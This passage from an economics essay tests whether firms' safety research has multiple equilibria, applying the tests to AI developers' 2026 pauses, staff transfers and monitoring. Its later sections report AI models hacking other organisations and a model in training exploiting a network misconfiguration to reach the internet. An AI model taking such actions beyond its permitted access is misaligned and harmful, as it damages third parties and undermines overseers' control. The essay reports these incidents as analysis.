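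The models also disagree about the effect of more competitors. In the 2026 paper that Polborn co-wrote, dividing the same resources among more firms increases risk. But Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), found that additional players make the group less reckless once there are at least two. In that model, disaster threatens if an unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. All players choose the same level of the activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be equilibria. The 2026 result comes from how firms divide a limited budget, which the earlier model leaves out. In Gan's model, labs keep their full computing power when others enter, and they race harder if each lab's share of the total hazard shrinks. If each lab's hazard stays the same, they may slow down, although the total risk still rises in the cases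 Gan calculated.

Requiring more safety work has different effects in these models because firms can adjust in different ways. In Gan's model, labs can speed up, and in Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer can leave work to the downstream company. In Tsoy's model, safety training does not slow anyone down, and a minimum safety standard for finished products does not lead the developer to cut back. Before applying any of these results, a modeller should list what else a firm could change once the law fixes its safety spending.

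The models with two or more equilibria are about caution, speed or release dates rather than safety research. Of the models in which firms choose safety research, the simple contest has complementarity too weak to produce a second symmetric equilibrium with positive safety spending, and Tsoy's supply chain has substitutes. Someone who claims that AI developers are stuck at a low level of safety research therefore can't rely on Fudenberg and Koh or *Both eyes open* for that conclusion. They would have to show that rivals' research raises the return to a developer's own research steeply enough to sustain a second equilibrium, or model how research changes the choice between racing and restraint.

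## Testing for multiple equilibria in research spending

A model can show that firms could settle at either a low or a high level of safety research, but showing that a real industry has two such levels takes data. The data must support both complementarity between the firms' investments and multiplicity, meaning that the same incentives can sustain more than one stable level. Complementarity is much easier to find, and evidence for it is easy to mistake for evidence of multiplicity.

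### Five predictions

If an industry has both a low and a high equilibrium, five patterns should appear in its spending. In the table below, a common shock is an event that changes every firm's incentives at once and so moves their spending together without any interaction between firms.

| Prediction | What it tests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A firm responds to a change that affects only its rival | Complementarity | The change reaches the firm by another route |
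| Firms' spending still moves together after the researcher removes common shocks | Complementarity | A common shock that the researcher missed |
| A temporary shock has lasting effects | Multiplicity | Slow adjustment, or staff and equipment that firms keep |
| A small change in incentives near a turning point causes a large jump | Multiplicity | A steep best response with only one equilibrium |
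| Comparable industries or periods cluster at separate levels | Multiplicity | Differences in incentives that nobody measured |

In the worked model, two firms settle at 1 or 6, with a tipping point at 2. Suppose both firms are at 1 and a new law raises only B's return to research, by 0.01. B's research rises by 0.0244, and A's rises by 0.0188 solely in response to B's. A adds 0.77 for each unit that B adds, which is close to the slope of its best response at that point (0.76). The same test at the high equilibrium would give about 0.64.

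Neither number is enough to establish that a second equilibrium exists, because firms can respond to each other in the same way in models with only one. The test can still refute the claim that an industry is stuck at low spending when high spending is also an equilibrium. If firms cut their research whenever rivals do more, low spending by every firm and high spending by every firm cannot both be equilibria.

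The other three predictions concern multiplicity directly, but each has a rival explanation. A jump in spending may mean that an equilibrium has disappeared, or that firms respond steeply to incentives. Only hysteresis can distinguish the two, so the jump is weak evidence until the incentive that caused it falls back and we can see whether spending stays high. Clusters of high and low spending are weak evidence unless the industries in both clusters face similar laws, customers and risks. For example, drug companies and toy makers may spend very different amounts on safety because regulators demand more from drug companies.

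Two equilibria can also exist without producing two visible clusters. If half of all industries are centered on 1 and half on 6, and other causes add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 2.5 or more, the combined distribution has a single peak. The data also form only one cluster if every industry happens to be at the low level.

### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose two firms pay no attention to each other's research. A serious accident somewhere in their industry occurs in half of all years and raises each firm's safety budget by 4 in that year. Each budget also varies for reasons of its own, with a standard deviation of 1. The accidents account for 4 of each budget's total variance of 5, so the correlation between the budgets is 0.8. A regression of one budget on the other also gives a slope of 0.8. Someone who read that slope as a best response would wrongly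 conclude that each firm matches four fifths of the other's increases.

Comparing only years with an accident, or only years without one, reduces the correlation to zero. In practice a researcher has to measure the shock, perhaps by counting newspaper reports, and will measure it badly. If the count explains half of the shared variance, controlling for it reduces the correlation only from 0.8 to about 0.67.

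A common shock can even hide the true direction of the interaction. If each firm in the example cuts its budget by 0.3 units for every unit the other spends, their investments are substitutes, yet the correlation between their budgets is still about 0.45.

Hidden shocks are not the only difficulty. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, examined what a researcher can learn about a group's influence on its members by observing how they all behave. He called this the reflection problem, since the average behaviour of a group reflects the behaviour of the people or firms in it. His linear model, put in terms of research, is

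*x* = β*m* + γ*z*,

where *x* is a firm's research, *m* is the average in its industry and *z* is the firm's own incentive, such as the compensation it would owe after an accident. (β here measures the response to other firms and not the spillover.) Averaging both sides over the industry gives *m* = γ*z̄*/(1 − β), where *z̄* is the industry's average incentive.

If every firm in an industry faces the same law, *z* is the same for all of them, and each firm does γ*z*/(1 − β) units of research. Suppose research rises by 2 units for each unit of *z*. Firms might ignore each other and respond strongly to the law (β = 0, γ = 2), match half of each other's research and respond half as strongly to the law (β = 0.5, γ = 1), or match three quarters of it and respond a quarter as strongly (β = 0.75, γ = 0.5). All three possibilities fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish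 between them.

Differences within industries can help to estimate γ and β separately. Suppose that, among firms in the same industry, those with one more unit of *z* do one more unit of research, while industries with one more unit of average *z* do two more units per firm. The comparison within industries gives γ = 1, and the comparison between industries then gives β = 0.5. This works only if average incentives differ between industries and industries do not differ in other ways that affect research. Manski's 1991 working paper describes the requirement as a "moderate" relationship between a person's group and the variables that directly affect that person's behaviour.

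The researcher also has to know beforehand which firms respond to which. Manski showed that researchers cannot infer the groups from data on behaviour alone, and that without knowing the groups they cannot tell whether any interaction exists. An AI developer might watch other AI developers, all large software companies, or only the competitor it fears most, and a researcher who picks the wrong group can find an effect that does not exist or miss one that does. Testing is easier when firms belong to several groups. Cohen-Cole (2004), in *Between-Group Spillovers*, argued that the reflection problem arises only in models where people respond to a single group.

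Even a perfect estimate of β would not show whether research spending has multiple equilibria. Manski's linear model has only one equilibrium unless β is exactly 1, so a linear regression assumes a single equilibrium from the start. To find a second one, the researcher has to let firms' response to other firms' spending differ between low, middle and high levels of that spending.

### Methods that isolate the interaction

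The usual solution is an instrument, something that changes the rivals' research and can affect the firm only through that change. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) used changes in American federal and state tax incentives for research. Suppose all of firm A's laboratories are in Ohio, all of firm B's are in Texas, and Texas introduces a tax credit for research. If B adds 8 units of research as a result and A adds 2, A's response is 0.25 units for each unit B adds.

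The example assumes that the credit does not affect A directly. If A also had a laboratory in Texas, its own costs would fall too, so the researcher would have to account for A's tax rate separately. The credit might also lead B to hire scientists whom A wanted, and A might then cut its research because salaries had risen. An accident, even one at B, is a poor instrument for the same reason, since A learns something about its own products from it.

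A further limitation of tax credits is that they make all research cheaper, so they show how A responds to B's whole research programme rather than to its safety research. An instrument for safety research would have to change B's safety spending alone, as a court ruling that increased only B's liability for accidents might do.

When firms choose between two levels, such as High and Low, a different method, published by Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang in 2012, can detect both multiple equilibria and the sign of the interaction. They assumed that each firm has private reasons for its choice, and that these are unrelated to other firms' private reasons after controlling for everything the researcher can observe. If all markets with the same observed conditions are in the same equilibrium, firms' choices in those markets should be uncorrelated, so a correlation implies that some of the markets are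 in different equilibria.

Suppose that each of two firms chooses High with probability 0.2 in half of the markets and with probability 0.8 in the other half. Each firm then chooses High half of the time overall. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose High in 25% of markets, but the actual share is 34% (the average of 4% and 64%). The excess shows that there are two equilibria and that the firms' choices are complements. If the choices were substitutes, one firm would choose High with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, with the roles varying between markets, and both would choose High in only 16% of markets.

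De Paula and Tang applied the method to the timing of commercial breaks on American radio stations. Its main weakness is the assumption that each firm's private reasons are unrelated to the other's. An accident that both firms know about but the researcher does not would also push the share above 25%, so the researcher could still mistake the hidden shocks in the earlier example for multiple equilibria. If the choices are uncorrelated, the researcher cannot tell from this whether they are complements or substitutes.

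In 2009, Federico Echenique and Ivana Komunjer addressed a different problem, which is that average research can mislead about the effect of an incentive when several equilibria exist. In the worked model, *a* is the part of the return that does not depend on the rival. When *a* is 0.5, the stable equilibria are 0.70 and 5.70, and if half of all industries are at each, average research is 3.20. Raising *a* to 0.6 raises the equilibria to 1 and 6. But if, by chance, 70% of the industries facing this stronger incentive are at the low level, their average is 2.5. The stronger incentive then appears to reduce research, although it raises research at both equilibria.

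Echenique and Komunjer showed that the lowest and highest quantiles still move in the right direction. In the example, the 10th percentile rises from 0.70 to 1 and the 90th from 5.70 to 6. Their test uses these extremes and does not require the researcher to know how industries end up at one equilibrium or the other. It tests whether a stronger incentive raises research when there may be several equilibria, so passing it does not show that there are several. The test also needs many observations, because the extremes of a small sample depend on one or two firms.

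### Large shocks

A temporary shock can reveal a second equilibrium if it is large enough to push firms past the tipping point. Suppose both firms in the worked model are at 6 when a recession forces them to cut their research. If they cut it to 2.5, they climb back to 6 afterwards, just as they would in an industry with a single equilibrium. If they cut it to 1.5, they fall further, to 1. In this model, a recession that halves safety research is therefore too small to reveal the second equilibrium.

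The best-known studies of large shocks concern cities and airports. Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied the Allied bombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War. If a city's size depends on firms and workers wanting to be where others already are, destroying much of it might shrink it permanently. In 2002, they found that most bombed cities had regained their former relative size within about 15 years. In 2008, they tested for multiple equilibria in 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries and found no support for them. Cities typically even recovered the industries they had before the war.

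Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf reached the opposite conclusion about German airports in 2011. Berlin was Germany's main air hub before the war. The hub moved to Frankfurt after the country was divided and did not return after reunification in 1990. Redding and his co-authors argued that German air traffic had shifted from one stable arrangement to another, and that differences in local economic conditions could not explain the move.

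Both findings may be right. Bombing destroyed buildings but left harbours, roads, property rights and surviving residents who wanted to go home. Everyone could also expect the others to return. The division of Germany lasted more than 40 years, during which airlines built their connections around Frankfurt. A hub is also an unusually strong case of complementarity, since each route makes the others more useful.

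A shock to research spending is more like the bombing if it lasts a year and leaves the laboratories and staff in place, and more like the division if it lasts long enough for teams to disperse. An industry's recovery from a short shock therefore does not rule out multiple equilibria, and its failure to recover from a long one may have a simpler explanation, such as facilities built during the shock that remain in use. Frankfurt, for example, might have kept much of its traffic after 1990 just because its runways and terminals were still there. Similarly, a firm that builds a crash-test centre with a temporary subsidy will probably keep using it whatever its rivals do.

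Governments could distinguish between the two explanations by subsidizing every firm in some industries and a single firm in others. In the worked model, a subsidy of 0.08 that runs for long enough has a lasting effect only if both firms get it. If the effect lasts just because firms keep what they have built, a single subsidized firm should stay at its higher level too.

### What ordinary corporate research shows

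In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested whether drug companies match one another's research. Ten companies, five American and five European, gave them confidential records covering 20 years. Together these companies did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records were detailed enough to compare spending on narrow programmes, such as a single class of blood-pressure drug.

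The two economists expected scientific discoveries to act as common shocks, so they tried to measure them. Cockburn (1999) recalled in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* that their most successful approach was to identify the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and treat each as an event that might prompt companies to invest. After they accounted for these shocks, a company's spending correlated only weakly with its competitors'. Cockburn's later account reports no correlation at all. A company's own budget from the previous year predicted its current budget almost completely.

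Competitors' results mattered more than their budgets. A company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured by important patents per research dollar, was about 2% more productive. If companies had been competing for a fixed stock of discoveries, one company's success should have left fewer for the others. Cockburn concluded that competing projects were, if anything, complements.

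It is puzzling that companies gained from rivals' discoveries but did not spend more when rivals did. One possible reason is slow adjustment. If a company closes only a tenth of the gap between its current and preferred budgets each year, a regression that holds last year's budget fixed shows only a tenth of its eventual response. A full response of 0.5 would appear as 0.05, which is hard to detect with ten companies. Cockburn and Henderson cautioned that their results do not rule out strategic behaviour. For example, a company that has fallen far behind may give up, which would weaken the correlation. The study also covers only drug discovery and leaves out clinical trials, where companies do much of their safety testing.

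Bloom and colleagues studied a much larger group of American companies, and Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015. Both studies measure how close each pair of firms is in products, based on the industries they sell in, and in technology, based on the fields they patent in. If firm A makes half of its sales in each of two industries and firm B makes all of its sales in one of them, their closeness in products is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. $100 million of research by B then adds $71 million to the pool of rival research that A faces.

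The table shows the percentage change in a firm's research, relative to its sales, when one of these pools grows by 1%. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Research by product rivals | Research by firms with similar technology |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, 705 firms | 0.083 (0.034) | 0.100 (0.076) |
| Lucking and colleagues, 1,985 firms | 0.054 (0.017) | 0.125 (0.034) |
| Lucking and colleagues, with tax instruments | 0.050 (0.026) | 0.198 (0.046) |

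The figures for product rivals bear most directly on complementarity, and all three are positive. Using tax instruments barely changes the estimate but makes it less precise, so it is significant only at the 10% level. The effect is also small. If rivals do 10% more research, a firm does about 0.5% more. (The text of the 2019 article gives 5.4%, but both quantities are in logarithms, so the coefficient implies about a tenth of that.) An effect this small is compatible with the weak correlation among the drug companies.

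If every other firm did 10% more research, both pools would grow by 10%. The two estimates together imply that a firm would then do about 1.7% more, or 2.4% more with the instrumented figures. A second equilibrium requires firms to match each other's increases at least one for one at some level of research, and these average responses are far below that.

However, the small averages do not rule out a second equilibrium. Firms spend most of their time at stable levels, where the slope is below 1 by definition. In the worked model, the slope exceeds 1 only in a middle range, which an industry crosses when moving from one stable level to the other. For example, a firm that waits until most of its rivals have a safety certificate might hardly respond to small changes above or below that point. Both studies fit a single response for all levels of research, so neither tests for such a range.

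In one version of Lucking and colleagues' regression, the coefficient on a firm's research in the previous year is 0.67, so about 13% of a temporary change would remain after five years and 2% after ten. Researchers who followed firms for only three or four years after a subsidy ended could mistake this slow return to the original level for hysteresis.

Low research is a coordination failure only if firms would be better off in an equilibrium where all of them did more. When product rivals do 1% more research, a firm's market value relative to its physical capital falls by about 0.09%. Rivals' research seems to make a firm do more research and leave it worse off, as burglar alarms do in the earlier example. When firms with similar technology do 1% more research, the ratio rises by 0.32% in the ordinary regression but by only 0.10% with tax instruments, which suggests that common shocks inflate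 the larger figure. With the instrumented estimates, the gain and the loss almost cancel out, so it is not clear that firms would prefer the equilibrium with more research.

Society might still prefer that firms do more research. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the social return to research is at least twice the private return, and Lucking and colleagues estimate that it is about four times as high. These ratios imply that firms do too little research, but that can also happen when there is only one equilibrium.

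Studies of formal alliances find a similar mixture of effects. In *R&D Networks* (2019), Michael König, Xiaodong Liu and Yves Zenou used records of research alliances and company accounts to estimate that research by a firm's partners encourages its own, while competition from firms in the same product market discourages it. The network helps with the reflection problem because a partner's other partners can affect the firm only through that partner. But each firm's best response in their model is linear, and they analyse the case with a single equilibrium.

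Other studies can look like tests of complementarity but measure something else. Inkmann's *Horizontal and Vertical R&D Cooperation* uses a 1993 survey of German manufacturers. His model includes suppliers as well as rivals, and for firms at the end of the supply chain, rivals' research efforts are complements only if 11β + 4δ exceeds 7, where β is now the spillover between rivals and δ the spillover from suppliers. This requires β to exceed 0.64 if nothing spills over from suppliers, and 0.45 if δ is 0.5. His data broadly fit the model's prediction that firms do less research when rivals can easily imitate them and more when knowledge flows between suppliers and customers. But he measured spillovers by asking firms how likely others were to imitate their innovations, so his results concern how research changes with the ease of imitation, not with the amount that rivals spend.

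### The missing evidence on safety research

No published study appears to have run any of these tests on safety research. Companies rarely report it separately, and their definitions differ when they do. The estimates for ordinary research are a poor substitute because companies do ordinary research largely to win sales, whereas they may do safety research to avoid lawsuits, regulation or a loss of public trust. Accidents also affect safety budgets far more than other research budgets, so common shocks are likely to be a bigger problem.

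The response is also hard to estimate precisely in small industries, which provide few observations. Lucking and colleagues used 28,130 yearly observations to estimate the response to product rivals with a standard error of 0.017. If precision depends only on the number of observations, a study of five firms over ten years would have a standard error of about 0.40, barely small enough to distinguish the response at the worked model's low equilibrium, 0.76, from zero.

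With so few firms, researchers may learn more from how managers reach their decisions. Manski lists people's own statements as a source of evidence on social effects, alongside experiments and observed behaviour. Minutes showing that a board approved a safety programme because a rival had announced one would be direct evidence of a response. Public statements are less trustworthy, since a company may blame its rivals to excuse its own low spending. Evidence of multiple equilibria would also have to show that, under current laws and market conditions, managers would keep a much larger programme if their rivals had one too.

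## What AI developers spend on safety, and whether it fits

To test the five predictions on AI developers, a researcher would need to know how much safety research each firm does and how that has changed. The firms have disclosed a pledge of computing power, some staff transfers, several pauses in training and the running cost of one monitoring system. These measure different things, and only some of them are research.

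### What each measure counts

| Measure | Includes | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Salaries, computing and grants to outside researchers | Sales lost because safety work delayed a product |
| Computing | Experiments on models, and often the running of safeguards | Researchers' time |
| Staff | People assigned to safety teams | Safety work in other teams, and work that AI agents do |
| Papers | Findings the firm chose to publish | Findings it kept private, and the size of each project |

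Staff counts have become harder to interpret because AI agents now do much of the work. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of a person's. At customer prices, the median researcher spent more than $600 a day running models, and a researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. Two safety teams of the same size could therefore differ more than tenfold in the computing they use.

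The main purpose of a project can also be hard to identify, so two accountants could reasonably classify the same project differently. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to act as people intend, has been closely tied to general progress in AI. One of his examples is training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which was also key to building the first AI assistants. OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its first reasoning model from users mainly to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring, but also to stop others from training their own models on it.

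The non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices. A company could improve its grade by publishing a better policy without doing any more research.

### Anthropic's totals

Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports from the prospectus that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. The company spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. Its net loss for that half-year exceeded $80 billion, but $72 billion of this was accounting charges linked to the rising value of notes it had issued.

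For the third quarter, the newsletter reports revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies operating costs of about $15 billion. These figures don't separate safety research from other work, so any estimate of safety's share based on them would be a guess.

The totals do help show whether a lack of money keeps safety research low. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Much of that is committed, since the company has cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years. Even so, a shortage of money is unlikely to explain any low level of safety research at Anthropic. A shortage of computing or qualified people is a more plausible reason.

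### The record by firm and date

| Date | Firm | What it did or promised | Kind of work | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Pledged 20% of the computing it had secured, over four years | Research | Company, but insiders say it never delivered |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Disbanded the team that was to receive it, then about 25 people | Research | Press |
| Reported February 2026 | OpenAI | Moved resources from experimental work to ChatGPT's models | Long-term research of all kinds | Current and former employees |
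| August 2026 | OpenAI | Added monitoring that costs about 20% of the computing it covers | Monitoring | Company |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused one kind of training for two weeks | Delay | Company |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | Delay | Company |
| By November 2026 | Anthropic | Moved dozens of technical staff, with more than 100 to follow | Research, monitoring and security combined | Company |
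| November 2026 | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Delay | Company |

The table has no spending figures for Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers, so it cannot show the industry's overall level of safety research. The missing figures are not evidence of high or low spending by these developers.

OpenAI made its 2023 pledge to Superalignment, a new team meant to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get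 computing power.

One of Kahn's sources added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. Suppose OpenAI could use 100 units of computing in the first year and its capacity then doubled every year. Under either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while the team's share of all computing fell. The share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth if the pledge meant 20 units a year, or from 5% to about 0.6% if it meant 5 units a year.

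The 20% figure from August 2026 is OpenAI's estimate of how much a monitoring system adds to the computing used for the activity it monitors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system, which checks models' activity as they work and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the monitored activity takes up a tenth of the company's computing, monitoring adds 2% to the total, and if it takes up half, monitoring adds 10%. The estimate covers running the safeguard but not the research that went into designing it.

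A pause in training gives safety researchers more time before the next model arrives, but it is not itself research and can interrupt theirs. After one of its models broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then prioritized moving safety and alignment work to secured systems, which suggests that the stoppage had delayed some of that work.

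Anthropic's transfers are closer to a change in research. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that build its models. The company is now moving more than 100 others. A hundred people are about 2% of its staff, but the proportional increase in safety staff depends on how many people already did this work. The second transfer would double their number if there were 100, and add a tenth if there were 1,000.

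Anthropic's figures also combine safety research with security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Protecting a model from theft may prevent a great deal of harm, but most of this work is maintenance, and any software company would do some of it.

The evidence on Google is about products. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that reposts news and commentary, counts four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google therefore seems to have kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic held some back. This does not show whether Google was doing more safety research at the same time or less.

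### What the firms say about acting alone

Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, describes a later pledge, made before the summer's incidents, to slow down only if every rival did the same, and objects that at least one rival never would. Cooperation in Sen's assurance problem can fail for the same reason, because each party cooperates only if it expects all the others to.

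In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic's prospectus was more guarded. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but the rest of the plan had to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

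Yet according to the same document, Anthropic had already chosen to delay pretraining, the first stage of training a new model, by more than a month. Amodei wrote in a second essay on 30 November that the delay would last six weeks or more, until January. He called this substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI has also said that it will act alone, but that acting alone is not enough. In *An Alien Mind*, published in September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back scaling by itself if necessary, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 22 November, Pachocki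 proposed that developers agree on common measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Eight days later, OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It added that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

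These statements fit both a coordination failure and a prisoner's dilemma, because acting alone puts a firm at a disadvantage in either case. A firm that was certain its rivals were being careful would be careful too in a coordination failure, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's complaint suggests that reliable information about rivals might be enough, as it would be in a coordination failure. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a model in which trust has a similar role, where stopping and racing are both equilibria when firms trust each other to an intermediate degree.

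Amodei wants legislation as well as information. Mathur reports his argument that legislation is necessary because the public could be at risk even if only one developer ignored safety standards. This argument makes public safety depend on the weakest link, but it doesn't specify what the careless developer would gain. A firm might ignore the standards because doing so is profitable when others follow them, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because it thinks the danger is exaggerated.

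Share prices offer a rough check on whether acting alone is expensive. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay. If investors thought the delay would increase profits, Anthropic did not need its rivals to act too, and no coordination failure was blocking a step of this size. But the prospectus had disclosed a delay five weeks earlier, so part of the news was old. Tech Trenches also points out that a widely followed share index added the company at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

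OpenAI's proposed thresholds would be difficult to verify. The company wants to base them on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between developers and don't capture the gains models make by reasoning in steps. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. Enforcing the thresholds would probably require evaluators with access to each firm's models.

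One advantage of thresholds over a spending minimum is that a firm could not meet them by relabelling other work as safety research. It would have to show that it can monitor its model reliably, so the amount of research would depend on how hard that turned out to be.

### Does one firm respond to a change at another?

OpenAI's tests of its Astra model come closest to showing a change at a single firm. On 7 August 2026, the company found that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The test results and the July break-in together led OpenAI to pause some of its training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic said it had no need to slow down.

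Taken literally, that is a response of zero. But Anthropic disclosed its own delay within 12 weeks, so it may have responded slowly. It may also have learned from Astra what its own next model could do, which would have given it a reason to be careful even if OpenAI had done nothing.

OpenAI followed Anthropic more visibly when Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that neither company has fully delivered, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. This imitation of a promise about oversight would count as evidence on safety research only if the evaluators' findings led the companies to do more of that research.

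Amodei describes how such imitation could spread. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have told them, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think it will help them get a job at Anthropic, which could lead rivals to overestimate the practice's importance.

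Even if Amodei is right, competition for recruits need not make safety investments complements. Suppose two similar firms compete for 100 recruits. Each gets 50 if both or neither adopt a safety practice, but if only one adopts it, that firm gets 70 and the other gets 30. Adopting the practice then gains a firm 20 recruits whether its rival adopts it (50 instead of 30) or not (70 instead of 50), so one firm's adoption doesn't strengthen the other's reason to adopt.

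Complementarity arises if a firm values extra recruits more when it has few of them. If their value is the square root of their number, the practice is worth about 1.6 against a rival that has it and 1.3 against one that does not. Amodei's account doesn't show whether there was complementarity. The companies might have adopted the practice because they learned from the candidates what recruits want.

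There is better evidence that competition reduces long-term research. Ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). The newspaper linked the shift to stiff competition from Google, Anthropic and others. A firm that cuts long-term research because its rivals are moving fast might restore some if they became more cautious. But the research at OpenAI was not only about safety, and the company was reacting to its rivals' products, so the case doesn't show how it would react if they did more safety research.

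### Do firms move together without a common shock?

Between July and September 2026, four large developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates.

| Disclosed | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code |
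| 30 July | Anthropic | Its review of 141,000 test runs found that Claude had hacked three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | Its Muse model hacked another company during a security test |
| 18 September | Google | Its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test |

Any of these developers could have decided to spend more on safety because of its own incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved towards safety in the following months, but two firms that ignored each other would also do this after a shared shock. Researchers would normally compare them with firms that escaped the shock, but all four developers in the table had an incident of the same kind.

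Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic's delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. If so, the July disclosures do not directly explain the delay, though they may have influenced what Anthropic now considers an adequate standard. ABC News also reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. If rivals are speeding up for the same reason, they all have more need of safety research, which gives them another common reason to invest in it, regardless of how they respond to one another.

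Google also had an incident, but it apparently kept releasing models. That doesn't rule out a common shock, because the same event can affect firms differently. Google's incident happened in May, so the company may have made changes before the public heard about it. Models released in October also reflect decisions made months earlier.

### Has a temporary shock had a lasting effect?

OpenAI's pauses ended, but other measures remained. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring across most uses of its frontier models, training without live internet access, and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

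This is not yet hysteresis, because the cause remains. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured network setting to get limited internet access, which led to the 11-day stop. Models have also kept getting more capable. OpenAI would have reason to keep its safeguards even if no other developer had any.

Some of these measures would probably survive even if the danger passed. OpenAI has rebuilt its research systems so that models run in isolated environments. Keeping such a system costs less than building one, so keeping it would not be evidence of hysteresis. Anthropic's staff transfers may be more informative, because the company could reverse them at any time. If the transferred staff stayed in their new teams for several years after the danger passed, and no new law explained why, that would be some evidence of hysteresis.

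If Kahn's sources are right, the computing promised in the 2023 pledge never arrived, so there was no increase in research that could have faded. The pledge is therefore better evidence that an announcement can overstate what a firm does than that a temporary push was too small to last.

### Did a small change cause a jump?

The changes in 2026 were substantial. Within three months, four developers disclosed break-ins by their AI models, and OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. Any economic model in which firms respond to danger would predict more safety work after that, even one with a single equilibrium.

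The record also does not show that safety research jumped. In the worked model, a move between equilibria raises each firm's investment from 1 to 6. Anthropic's starting number is unknown, so its transfers could be a large increase or a minor one. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring could have replaced safeguards that took fewer resources or added to them. The work at both companies may have grown steadily for years and only looked like a sudden change because they announced several measures within a few months.

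### Are there separate clusters?

Similar firms whose investments are complements settle at the same level of investment, so a split in which OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on safety and Google spends little would not be evidence of two equilibria. The spending figures needed to show such a split also do not exist.

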